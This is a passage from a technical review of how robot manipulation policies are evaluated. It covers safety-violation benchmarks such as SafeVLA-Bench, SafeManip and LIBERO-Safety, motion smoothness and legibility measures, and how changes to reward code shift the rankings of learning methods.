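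These figures all come from training and testing with the same damage formula, so they can't show whether it corresponds to real damage. A test on a physical arm is more persuasive because the researchers judged the rollouts by visible outcomes, such as toppled bottles and water on a laptop. They compared a policy trained on filtered demonstrations with one trained on demonstrations recorded without health bars, in 20 trials each. The first policy completed the task in 75% of trials and the second in 70%, but their safe completion rates were 65% and 5%. Both policies received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them with a camera, and those positions would be harder to get in a home.

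Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate the physics and that somebody has to set the parameters for each object. They suggest that language models could help set them. Setting these parameters is much like listing forbidden contacts, except that the settings for a wineglass can be reused in every scene that contains one.

### People in the workspace

None of these measures accounts for a person who reaches across the table while the robot is working. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shares the workspace with a two-armed robot. A trial succeeds only if the robot completes each subtask, follows the agreed order or the person's cues, and avoids colliding with the person or anything they are holding.

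The rule sets no force limit, so even a light bump fails the trial. This is simple, but it can't apply literally to every task. In one task, the person hands the robot a duster, which the robot can't take without touching something the person is holding. The people scoring the trials presumably make an exception for this task, and a programmer would have to write the same exception into code.

The dataset addresses a limitation of imitation learning: a policy trained on a demonstrator working alone has no examples of moving out of someone's way. Song, Jeong and colleagues trained policies on about 200 demonstrations per task, recorded either with or without a person present. Training on demonstrations with a person present improved success most in the two tasks where the robot and the person work side by side, and it greatly reduced collisions.

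In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators stopped the robot's arms when somebody reached in, and the policy trained on these recordings often hit the person anyway. The policy learned to avoid people only after the operators began pulling the arms back.

The researchers then counted how often the robot pulled back when a person's arm entered its workspace, stopping the count at the first failure in each trial. With π0.5, the robot pulled back in all 92 encounters across the two tasks. With GR00T N1.6, it did so in 89% of 47 encounters in waste sorting and 95% of 63 in box packing. Even with no failures in 92 encounters, the true collision rate could still be about 3%, which would be far too high for a robot that meets people hundreds of times a day.

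Safe behaviour didn't guarantee that the robot would finish the task. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of waste-sorting trials and 85% of box-packing trials. In another test, two people took turns at the waste-sorting table, and the robot avoided 44 of 46 potential collisions. The other two happened when both people moved at the same time, which never occurs in the training data.

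## Direct, smooth and readable motion

A robot can complete a task without spilling, hitting or breaking anything and still move badly. It might take an indirect path, shake, stop halfway for no apparent reason, or reach so ambiguously that the person beside it can't tell which object it is going for.

### Four measures and what they miss

A simple measure of directness is the length of the hand's path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

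path ratio = Σ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖ / ‖x_end − x_start‖

Here xₜ is the hand's position at step t, and a straight path scores 1. Completion time is an even simpler measure. Neither measure depends on how smooth the motion is.

Many measures of smoothness rely on jerk. The most basic one averages the size of the jerk over the movement, but this average depends heavily on speed. Performing the same movement in twice the time divides it by eight. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian et al., 2015), a paper on assessing patients' movements, argues that a valid measure must not depend on how large a movement is or how long it takes. The paper defines an unsmooth movement as one that keeps slowing down and speeding up again.

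One measure that meets their standard is log dimensionless jerk (LDLJ). With v for the speed and T for the duration, it is

LDLJ = −ln[(T³ / v_peak²) × ∫(d²v/dt²)² dt]

(The paper prints T⁵, but the units cancel only with T³.) LDLJ is very sensitive to measurement noise, so Balasubramanian and colleagues propose an alternative called spectral arc length (SPARC). It splits the speed over time into frequencies, plots the strength of each, and measures the length of the resulting curve:

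SPARC = −∫√[(1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)²] dω, from ω = 0 to ω_c

V̂ is the strength at frequency ω relative to the strength at zero frequency, and ω_c is a cut-off above which little strength remains. If the speed rises and falls once, the curve is simple. Stops and starts add ripples, which make the curve longer. For both measures, a value nearer zero means a smoother movement.

Suppose a hand moves between two points 50 cm apart, and its speed rises and falls in an even bell shape. In the third row it does this twice, so it stops for an instant halfway. (Jerk is measured along the path, and the SPARC cut-off is where the strength falls below 5%.)

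| Movement | Path ratio | Time | Mean jerk | LDLJ | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, fast | 1.0 | 1 s | 11.5 m/s³ | −5.3 | −1.4 |
| Straight, slow | 1.0 | 2 s | 1.4 m/s³ | −5.3 | −1.4 |
| Straight, with a stop halfway | 1.0 | 2 s | 5.8 m/s³ | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Detour | 1.5 | 2 s | 2.2 m/s³ | −5.3 | −1.4 |

Mean jerk rates the movement with the stop as twice as smooth as the fast, uninterrupted one. LDLJ and SPARC correctly rank the uninterrupted movement as smoother, but they give the detour the same score as the straight path because they depend only on how the speed varies. None of the measures in the table depends on whether the hand passed over a laptop.

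Some tasks also require a robot to slow down and speed up. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that even healthy people slow down sharply partway when they reach a target by way of another point, and so warn against comparing smoothness across different tasks. The load matters too. *Novel Platform for Quantitative Assessment of Functional Object Interactions After Stroke* has people carry a cup with a ball rolling inside it, and predicts that they will move less smoothly than without the ball.

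The evidence for SPARC comes mainly from studies of human movement. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a systematic review that found it to be the only valid smoothness measure for reaching after a stroke. This is a good reason to trust SPARC as a measure of motor control, but it does not prove that people judge robots by it.

### Predictable and legible motion

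Someone working beside a robot also needs to know what it is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer quickly and confidently work out the goal. A straight reach toward one of two mugs that stand close together is predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either mug.

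Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both definitions into scores. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, meaning that it keeps some cost C low, such as the length of its path. Predictability is then

predictability = exp(−C)

For legibility, they calculate how likely each goal looks partway through the movement. If the goals seemed equally likely at the start, then

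P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(V(start) − V(hand))

where V is the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal from the given point. A goal looks more likely the more progress the hand has made towards it. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

For example, suppose the two mugs are 20 cm apart and 50 cm in front of the hand, the robot is reaching for the right-hand one, and each centimetre of path carries a penalty of 0.2. The probabilities apply when the hand has covered half the forward distance.

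| Path | Length | Probability of the right-hand mug | Predictability relative to the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 51 cm | 68% | 1 |
| Bends 10 cm to the right | 55 cm | 88% | 0.48 |
| Passes a metre to the right | 196 cm | 98% | Almost 0 |

A bend that adds only 4 cm makes the goal much clearer but halves the predictability score. The last row shows a fault in the model, because anyone watching a hand swing a metre to the side would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa show that pursuing legibility can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable under their own cost function too, so they put an upper limit on C.

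To find a good limit, they showed people a dot moving towards one of two targets and recorded how soon each person identified the right one. The 297 usable responses covered seven limits. Legibility scores rose as the limit was loosened to 40, then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. They were more confident about the goal at a limit of 40 than at 320, and more likely at 320 to believe the dot was heading for neither target.

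Legibility can conflict with safety as well. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples with an obstacle, the legible path runs closer to the obstacle than the predictable path does, because bending that way makes the goal clearer. If a laptop stood to the right of the two mugs, a legible reach for the right-hand mug would bend towards the laptop.

In Dragan's (2015) *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, people worked with a robot on a physical task, and the results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved both performance and people's trust or comfort. A review of earlier research in *But where are you going*, a study of mobile robots, lists predictability, communication about motion, speed and proximity among the most important issues for people who share a space with robots.

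### When people want a detour

People often expect direct motion. In another experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, with 432 participants, some participants drew the path they expected before watching a reach. They mostly drew straight lines for a moving dot and for a human arm. Averaged over all the videos, participants also rated the straight path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the curved one on a seven-point scale. This effect was small, and it disappeared for HERB, a two-armed robot. Many people drew a curved path for HERB, and the curved reach matched their expectations at least as well as the straight one.

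The researchers then asked five new people what they expected HERB to do, and each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that a direct reach would knock over the other object. Another expected a robot to be more careful than a person. Five people are too few to establish what the public expects, but these two answers make sense because a detour is reasonable if there is something to avoid.

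People don't necessarily prefer the path they expect, either. The ratings that Genua and colleagues collected are more direct evidence of preference, and shorter paths were rated somewhat higher. But the tasks were things like stacking cubes and closing drawers, where a longer path has few advantages.

In the household and supermarket tasks that Jain and colleagues describe, the best route depends on both what the robot is carrying and what it passes, so the straight path is often wrong. A robot should move a heavy item around fragile ones, not over them, and keep a knife well away from people. It should keep eggs upright and close to the surface below, so that a drop does less damage. It should keep liquids well away from electronics, but it can move a towel directly over a laptop. Their six example properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic) already give 36 combinations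 of carried object and nearby object.

Jain and colleagues also tested a planner with some hand-coded preferences, such as keeping a glass of water upright. They compared its ranking with experts' ratings of 2,100 household trajectories on a scale of 1 to 5. The planner scored 0.44 on average, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A more thorough set of rules might have done better, but they found some preferences hard to specify, including the one about heavy and fragile items.

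A path ratio of 1.5 can thus be either a fault or a sensible precaution. A fairer ratio would divide the path's length by the length of the shortest path a person would accept, rather than by the straight-line distance. But finding that path requires the same rules about knives, eggs and laptops that made the problem difficult.

### How rewards affect motion by accident

Distance-based rewards and discounting both favour a quick arrival, as the cup example showed. Many rewards also penalise large actions, which is meant to keep the motion calm. None of these guarantees that the motion will look natural.

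Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated robot hands on 20 tasks, such as catching objects and unscrewing a bottle cap. The standard reward for most of these tasks has the form

r = c₀ + c₁d_left + c₂d_right + c₃d_target + c₄f(a), with f(a) = Σaᵢ²

The first two distances are from each hand to its grasping point. The third term measures how far the object is from its target position and orientation, and f is the action penalty. For most tasks the discount factor was 0.96 per step, at about 24 steps a second, so a reward one second later is worth 38% as much.

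The penalty on action size is meant to smooth the motion, but its effect depends on what an action represents. If actions are changes in position, the penalty favours small movements. In these tasks, an action sets a target angle for each finger joint, so the penalty depends on the hand's pose and not on how far the fingers move. A hand that keeps still with its fingers bent is penalised at every step.

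Policies trained on this reward often completed the tasks, but with twisted fingers and overstretched hands. Ding and colleagues asked five people to watch pairs of videos and choose the more human-like motion. They trained a model to predict these choices, added its score to the original reward, and repeated the process four times. In a final comparison of 500 pairs, people preferred the new motion in 35.7% of cases, preferred the original in 13.4%, and weren't sure in the other 50.9%.

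When people had a clear opinion, they chose the new motion about three times out of four. For a task with a pen, they chose it 74% of the time and never chose the original. But the same five people supplied both the training choices and the final judgments, and they were judging whether the motion looked human, which isn't quite the same as whether they liked it. The average success rate also fell from 55% to 47%. On four new tasks, people still chose the new motion more often than the original (24.9% versus 13.0%), and success barely changed.

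The researchers also tried to improve the motion with hand-designed penalties on joint torque and energy use. Average success on four tasks fell from 71% to 45%. The hands made fewer unnecessary movements, but their joints became stiff. In the bottle-cap task, the fingers stayed almost straight and success dropped from 63% to zero. Other penalty weights might have worked better, but the attempt shows that a reward term that seems to describe natural motion can produce unnatural motion.

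Policies trained by imitation can move jerkily for reasons unrelated to reward. Many of them predict actions in short sequences called chunks. To avoid pauses, the robot carries out one chunk while computing the next. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *LAGO Policy* that the new chunk is based on observations that are out of date by the time the robot uses it, so it may not join up with the previous one. They train the policy with varying delays and smooth its output with a separate optimiser before the arm moves. The optimiser can also plan around obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations.

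### Similar success rates, different motion

RoboEval, the two-armed benchmark mentioned earlier, reports measures of motion alongside success. Its eight tasks include lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve, and it comes with more than 3,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control. Wang and colleagues divide the measures of motion into three groups:

- **Efficiency:** completion time and the length of the path.
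- **Safety and stability:** mean jerk, collisions and slips of the grasped object.
- **Coordination:** differences in height and velocity between the two hands.

They tested six policies with 50 or so rollouts per task. In two tasks, π0.5 and a smaller policy called ACT had similar success rates, with margins of error of about 14 percentage points, but moved very differently:

| | Pack Box: π0.5 | Pack Box: ACT | Pack Box: people | Lift Tray: π0.5 | Lift Tray: ACT | Lift Tray: people |
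|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 54% | 48% | – | 32% | 26% | – |
| Path length | 4.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.3 m | 4.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.5 m |
| Completion time | 3.7 s | 3.4 s | 0.7 s | 5.9 s | 5.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Mean jerk (m/s³) | 27.6 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 26.8 |
| Height difference between hands | 10 cm | 8 cm | 5 cm | 14 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm |

Someone choosing between the two policies for a home would want to know this, especially if the robot had to carry a full tray. But the averages include failed rollouts, which make up about half of rollouts in the box task and more than two thirds in the tray task. π0.5 might move directly when it succeeds and wander when it fails, while ACT might get stuck when it fails. Separate figures for successful rollouts would show whether this is the case. The same problem affects a comparison of GR00T and Diffusion Policy at stacking blocks. GR00T's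 arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per rollout and Diffusion Policy's 2.0 times, but the policies succeeded in only 4% and 6% of rollouts respectively, so these figures come almost entirely from failures.

Across all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was best in 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures (33%). Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. A policy picked at random from six would come first about 17% of the time, so success carries some information about the other measures. The 104 comparisons also overlap substantially, since the three measures of path length almost always rise and fall together.

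Mean jerk is a poor way to compare the smoothness of movements made at different speeds. ACT has lower jerk than the human demonstrators in all eight tasks, and the velocities of its two hands match more closely. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in jerk to learned policies smoothing the motion and to the small corrections people make during teleoperation. Speed probably matters more. The demonstrators packed the box five times faster than ACT, and slowing a movement down fivefold divides its jerk by about 125. At ACT's pace, their mean jerk would be around 0.2 m/s³, about a thirtieth of ACT's.

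Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could also use these measures as training signals. LDLJ or SPARC would be safer for this than mean jerk, which a policy could reduce just by moving slowly.

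## How success rates look when the missing criteria are counted

To measure what ordinary success checks leave out, Fan and colleagues ran 24 existing policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. They did not change the tasks, the success checks or the policies. They saved the forces, positions and torques that the simulators already compute and checked them against a set of safety rules called SafeVLA-Bench.

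### Eight families of rules

Each family limits one quantity, and a formula in signal temporal logic requires the limit to hold throughout the rollout:

| Rule | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Force of any contact | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | The difference between touching and pushing |
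| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° | A cautious estimate of when a cup spills |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Slippage that comes before an obvious drop |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | The Franka Panda arm's limit for its first four joints |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None | The shape of the arm |

Fan and colleagues fixed these limits before evaluating any policy, so they didn't tune them to the results. But the limits are rough. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took a force limit of 140 N, not 200 N, from ISO/TS 15066, which concerns contact with people, not furniture. The torque limit is lenient for the wrist joints, whose own limit is 12 N·m.

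In the cup task, these rules would detect a robot that pushes the laptop or tips the cup, but not one that carries the cup over the keyboard without touching anything else, or one that spills an upright cup by accelerating too hard.

### Switching rules off

Some tasks require actions that a rule forbids, such as tilting a bottle to fit it into a wine rack or moving part of the furniture to open a drawer. SafeVLA-Bench therefore tags each task with what the robot must do and what it handles, and each rule lists the tags it requires and the tags that cancel it. For example, a "non-spillable" tag cancels the tilt rule for empty bowls and sealed groceries. Between three and seven rules remain active in each task, and the tilt rule applies to only five of the 40 LIBERO tasks.

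Using shared tags avoids writing a separate list of exceptions for every task, but a cancelled rule stays off for the whole rollout. In the LIBERO task where the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it, the stove's knob has to move, so the rule about bystander objects doesn't apply. A robot that knocks something aside while carrying the pot therefore receives no penalty.

Other exceptions have no practical effect. For opening a drawer, the tags cancel the limit on force between the arm and furniture, because the arm has to pull the handle. But the limit on the force of any contact, also 200 N, still applies to the handle.

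### The severity index

A contact of 201 N and a contact of 500 N both break the 200 N rule. To distinguish them, Fan and colleagues define a severity for each violation:

severity = (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit), up to a maximum of 1

For most rules the severe value is twice the limit, so the 201 N contact scores 0.005 and the 500 N contact scores 1. Each rollout gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it breaks no rule. A policy's Violation Severity Index is the average score over all its rollouts.

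The index is less informative about moved objects. Shifting a salt shaker by 8 mm scores 0.6, and shifting it by 10 mm scores 1, the same as sweeping it off the counter. Any contact between parts of the arm also scores 1, though Fan and colleagues point out that equal scores under different rules don't mean equal harm.

### LIBERO: high success and frequent violations

Fifteen of the eighteen policies tested on LIBERO had success rates above 90%, but those fifteen broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their rollouts. The gap between success and rule-following was widest in the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the average policy succeeded in 94.7% of rollouts but followed the rules in only 68.3%.

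Two kinds of violation accounted for most of these figures. Where the rules applied, 12.2% of LIBERO rollouts exceeded the force limit and 9.7% moved a bystander object too far. No rollout on either benchmark broke the torque limit, and none on LIBERO broke the slip rule, which RoboCasa-365 can't check. The slip formula may explain why LIBERO had no slip violations. It compares the object's height with a baseline, and if that baseline is the object's starting height, an object that slides back down to the table would never break the rule.

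GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA (94.2% against 69.4%) but had fewer rollouts without a safety violation (72.0% against 77.4%). MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate, 97.9%, and came fifth on safety, but that ranking means little. Its 80.9% of rollouts without a violation is close to the best result of 82.0%, and with 800 rollouts per policy, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance.

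### RoboCasa-365: more success, no more safety

On 18 kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes broke a rule. The table gives the results for all nine policies, with 900 rollouts each. The "safe successes" column shows the share of all rollouts that reached the goal without a violation, calculated from the published figures.

| Policy | Success rate | Rollouts without a violation | Successes that broke a rule | Safe successes | Severity index |
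|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% | 44% | 0.233 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 46% | 37% | 0.276 |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 47% | 34% | 0.241 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41% | 34% | 0.222 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 46% | 29% | 0.253 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 56% | 21% | 0.268 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% | 23% | 0.255 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 47% | 23% | 0.195 |
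| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38% | 20% | 0.318 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has by far the highest success rate but ranks sixth of nine by share of rollouts without a violation. That ranking sounds worse than it is, because seven of the nine policies have violation-free rates between 48.9% and 53.1%, and chance alone could produce differences of that size. Fan and colleagues also tested the policies in two groups with different starting states, which makes comparisons between the groups less exact. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is still the best choice for someone who wants the job done safely, because it has the most safe successes.

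Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but the two policies break safety rules in the kitchen about equally often. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has fewer unsafe failures (12% of rollouts versus 28%) but more unsafe successes (38% versus 20%).

Over 18,000 rollouts on the two benchmarks, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. Even so, raising the success rate improves safety only weakly. When two policies are compared within a group of tasks, the one that succeeds more often is also the safer one in roughly two thirds of cases, compared with half by chance.

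Fan and colleagues also checked whether policies looked safe because they did nothing. In most groups of rollouts, the robot touched something every time. The largest share of rollouts without contact was 7.2%, for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 on RoboCasa-365.

### The policy, the task or the rule

For each of the 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the policy whose successes broke rules least often. On 26 tasks, even that policy had some unsafe successes. On four, more than half of its successes were unsafe:

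- moving an object from a drawer to the counter (100%)
- turning a knob in LIBERO (89.5%)
- moving an object from the counter to a cabinet (76.7%)
- turning on a microwave (57.1%)

When every success by every policy breaks a rule, as in the drawer task, the cause may lie outside the policies. The drawer could be too cramped for the arm to reach in without hard contact. For the knob and the microwave, the rule is questionable, since pressing or turning something is the whole task and nobody has established that 200 N would damage it. But the policies could also share a flaw, especially if they were trained on similar demonstrations. Retraining a policy on SafeVLA-Bench's labels reduced violations, so at least some are avoidable.

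Applying the rules to human demonstrations would help distinguish between these explanations. If careful people operating the same arm also exceed 200 N, the task or the limit needs to change.

### How much depends on the limits

Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with different limits. The figures are average shares of rollouts without a violation:

| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
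| Main limits | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| Displacement limit of 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Tilt limit of 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% |
| 500 N, 50 mm, 30° and 176 N·m together | 94.9% | 81.8% |

The absolute share of rollouts counted as unsafe depends on the force limit. If kitchen furniture can take 500 N, about a quarter of RoboCasa-365 rollouts would be unsafe rather than half.

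The order of the policies is steadier. Fan and colleagues compared rankings before and after six moderate changes, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.84, but that includes many comparisons in which the new limit changed no policy's score, as with the torque limit. Without those, the average was 0.75, which means that about seven in eight pairs of policies stayed in the same order. The top position changed more easily. With a force limit of 500 N, a different policy came first on safety in all five groups of tasks, though the scores were so close that a small shift was enough to change which policy led.

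Force is also the quantity that simulators compute least accurately. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both benchmarks, computes contacts once per step, which smooths short impacts, and the size of a force peak partly reflects the engine's approximations. The typical force violation lasted one control step (50 milliseconds) on LIBERO and four (200 milliseconds) on RoboCasa-365, while a displaced object typically stayed displaced for more than two seconds.

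To see how much the brief peaks mattered, Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps. This removed 64% of force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The fifteen policies with high success on LIBERO still broke a rule in 10% to 22% of rollouts, and 26% to 46% of RoboCasa-365 successes were still unsafe. The gap between success and safety is real under these rules, but on LIBERO much of it consists of knocks that last a twentieth of a second in an inexact simulation.

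### A small test on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to put four packaged items in a box with a low-cost SO-101 arm. The arm had no calibrated force sensors, so one of the researchers judged two of the eight rules from video: whether any other object visibly moved, and whether the item slipped or fell before the robot released it over the box.

The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 rollouts, and 4 of those successes broke a rule. In all four, the item slipped or dropped early but still landed in the box, and in one of them the robot also moved another object. With so few rollouts, the true share of successes that break a rule could be from about 6% to 34%. The test shows that such successes happen outside simulation, but it can't confirm the simulated rates and provides no evidence about force. The item slipped in 6 of the 28 rollouts in which the robot lifted it,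 whereas the slip rule never detected a slip in simulation.

### Counting violations per opportunity

A policy that does more has more chances to do something wrong. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one. For example, a robot that drops one object during a rollout has an unstable-grasp rate of 0.1 if it grasped ten objects, but a rate of 1 if it grasped only that one.

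Like SafeVLA-Bench, SafeManip leaves the tasks and success checks of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 unchanged. It covers 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboCasa-365 tasks. Huang and colleagues drew on workplace safety guidance and the US Food Code to choose its rules, which concern the order of events more than physical limits. For example, after touching raw food, the robot must be sanitised before it touches anything clean. It must not put a second plate in an occupied microwave, and any object it releases must come to rest.

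SafeManip's rules use a logic that returns only true or false, so they don't measure how serious a violation is. Its monitor can count repeated violations because it resets once the robot has recovered, whereas an ordinary monitor stays in its "failed" state after the first one.

On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its rollouts. On LIBERO, the range was 3% to 27%. SafeManip's figures for RoboCasa-365 are lower than SafeVLA-Bench's, but the two use different rules and select different tasks. They also define "collision" differently. SafeManip's default setting allows a forbidden contact for 20 steps, or one second, so it would not count many of the brief knocks that SafeVLA-Bench does.

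Huang and colleagues also compared success with violations per opportunity. Among seven policies on LIBERO, the more successful ones were much safer, with a correlation of −0.99. Much of that correlation may come from one weak policy, OpenVLA, which had by far the worst collision rate. Among five policies on RoboCasa-365, the correlation was +0.66, which would suggest that more successful policies were less safe, but five are too few to rule out chance.

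Huang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, testing three versions of GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The more successful versions held objects more steadily but more often failed to get things into the right container. As in SafeVLA-Bench, higher success rates in the kitchen didn't come with more careful behaviour overall.

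Failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, so longer attempts don't fully explain why failures are riskier. The exception was plating and serving food, where successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 across all rollouts. This suggests that rough handling sometimes helped the robot finish.

Huang and colleagues also tested their rules on human demonstrations. On RoboCasa-365, the monitor found violations in 0.73% of its checks of these demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer examined all 81 violations found in demonstrations from the two benchmarks and agreed with every one. The rules can therefore be followed with the same robots, and they rarely raise false alarms. The reviewer examined only 19 cases in which the monitor had found no violation, so there is less evidence about how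 many violations it misses.

### Making safety part of success

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes safety in the success condition. Of its 75 new tasks, 60 test physical safety, such as reaching around clutter or avoiding a hand that holds an object, and 15 test whether a model recognises dangerous instructions. In the physical tasks, any forbidden contact or excessive gripping force immediately ends the rollout as a failure.

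Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, in which a planning program generated most of the motion. π0.5 did best overall. It succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts with familiar, stationary obstacles on the table, far below the 96.6% that Fan and colleagues measured for it on the original LIBERO tasks.

Unsafe behaviour cannot explain most of the difference of almost 39 points, since only 2.7% of the rollouts ended in a collision. In most of the failures, the robot ran out of time, got its arm into an awkward position or went for the wrong object. The tasks and the training data also differed. On one of the hardest sets of tasks, a planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of rollouts with no collisions, while π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%.

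A combined score can also hide a change in safety that separate figures would show. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%, but its success rate fell by only 1.7 points.

A new task can have a strict success condition without affecting older results, because there are none. Changing the condition on an established benchmark would make new scores hard to compare with older ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds in 81.9% of its RoboCasa-365 rollouts by the usual check, but it would score 44% if success also required following SafeVLA-Bench's rules. That would look like a step backwards beside a published score of 60% for an older policy, and nobody could correct the older score without the original recordings or a new test.

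Reporting safety separately avoids this problem and keeps more information. Readers can calculate the combined score of 44% from the success rate and the share of successes that were unsafe. They can't recover either figure from the combined score alone, because a policy that never broke a rule and succeeded in 44% of rollouts would have the same score. Stopping a rollout at the first violation loses even more information, because it leaves no record of whether the robot would have finished the task or what else it would have hit.

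### What researchers should report

Advice on reporting predates all three benchmarks. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Of three researchers watching, two considered the attempt a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that researchers:

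- write a detailed definition of success in advance, and have someone else do the scoring
- alternate between policies in one session, without telling the scorer which is running
- match the starting conditions, and give the number of rollouts as well as percentages
- fill in a list of yes-or-no questions for each rollout, including whether the robot hit anything
- measure qualities such as smoothness, and describe how the robot failed

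Starting conditions can matter more than the policy. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from one set of starting positions. After somebody reorganised the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions.

The extra measures can also distinguish policies with similar success rates. In an example report by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. The first policy's failures were mostly in grasping or keeping hold of the bar. The second picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. The researchers note that people working with the robot might prefer one of these faults to the other. Their report doesn't give the number of collisions with other items, but it makes clear that these did not count as failures.

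Newer benchmarks follow parts of this advice. SafeVLA-Bench gives margins of error and starts the policies it compares from the same states. LIBERO-Safety reports collisions, completion time and smoothness as well as success. SPECOLA implements the paper's proposal to use signal temporal logic as a working tool. Public rankings have changed less. Fan and colleagues write that the standard leaderboards for VLAs still rank policies mainly by whether they reach the goal.

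A plain success rate is worth keeping for three reasons. Anyone can measure it by watching a real robot, whereas the SO-101 test could apply only two of SafeVLA-Bench's eight rules. It doesn't depend on a force limit, whereas changing the limit from 100 N to 500 N can shift a measure that uses one by 50 points. It also leaves less room to pick a flattering number. On RoboCasa-365, a different model leads on each of SafeVLA-Bench's four main measures: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest success rate, RLDX-1 the most rollouts without a violation, π0 the fewest unsafe successes and π0.5 the lowest severity. π0 and π0.5 have the two lowest success rates of the nine models, and π0 has few unsafe successes largely because it has few successes.

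These arguments support keeping the success rate, but not reporting it alone. The share of rollouts that succeed without breaking a rule would be a sensible second number, provided that the rules and their limits are public. A robot that stays safe but never completes the task would score zero on it. On RoboCasa-365, a buyer could have seen from this number that the best policy available succeeds without breaking a rule less than half the time.

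## When the reward code changes which method looks best

Published rankings of learning methods can change when the reward code changes, even if the tasks and the success check stay the same. Researchers usually compare methods by training a policy with each one and reporting the success rates. If one policy learned from a reward that was easier to learn from, its method looks better than it is.

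### Two reward sets under one name

This happened with Meta-World, the 50-task benchmark whose pick-and-place formula appears earlier. Its developers replaced the original rewards, now called V1, with a new set, V2, but kept the benchmark's name. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) explain in an appendix to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* that their baseline scores differ from the original ones because the developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems. Many researchers evidently missed the change, although they could have learned of it from the project's public issue tracker. McLean and colleagues found that papers had been comparing V1 scores with V2 scores for years.

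The V1 and V2 rewards differ greatly in scale. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step at success, while the V2 reward runs from 0 to 10. The totals for different tasks are also closer together under V2.

Reward scale matters most when one policy has to learn many tasks at once. These methods learn a value function, a network that predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state, and train it by reducing its squared error. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step at success and another gives 120. If the network's predictions are 10% off in both, the squared error is 100 times larger in the first task, so training mostly improves the predictions for that task.

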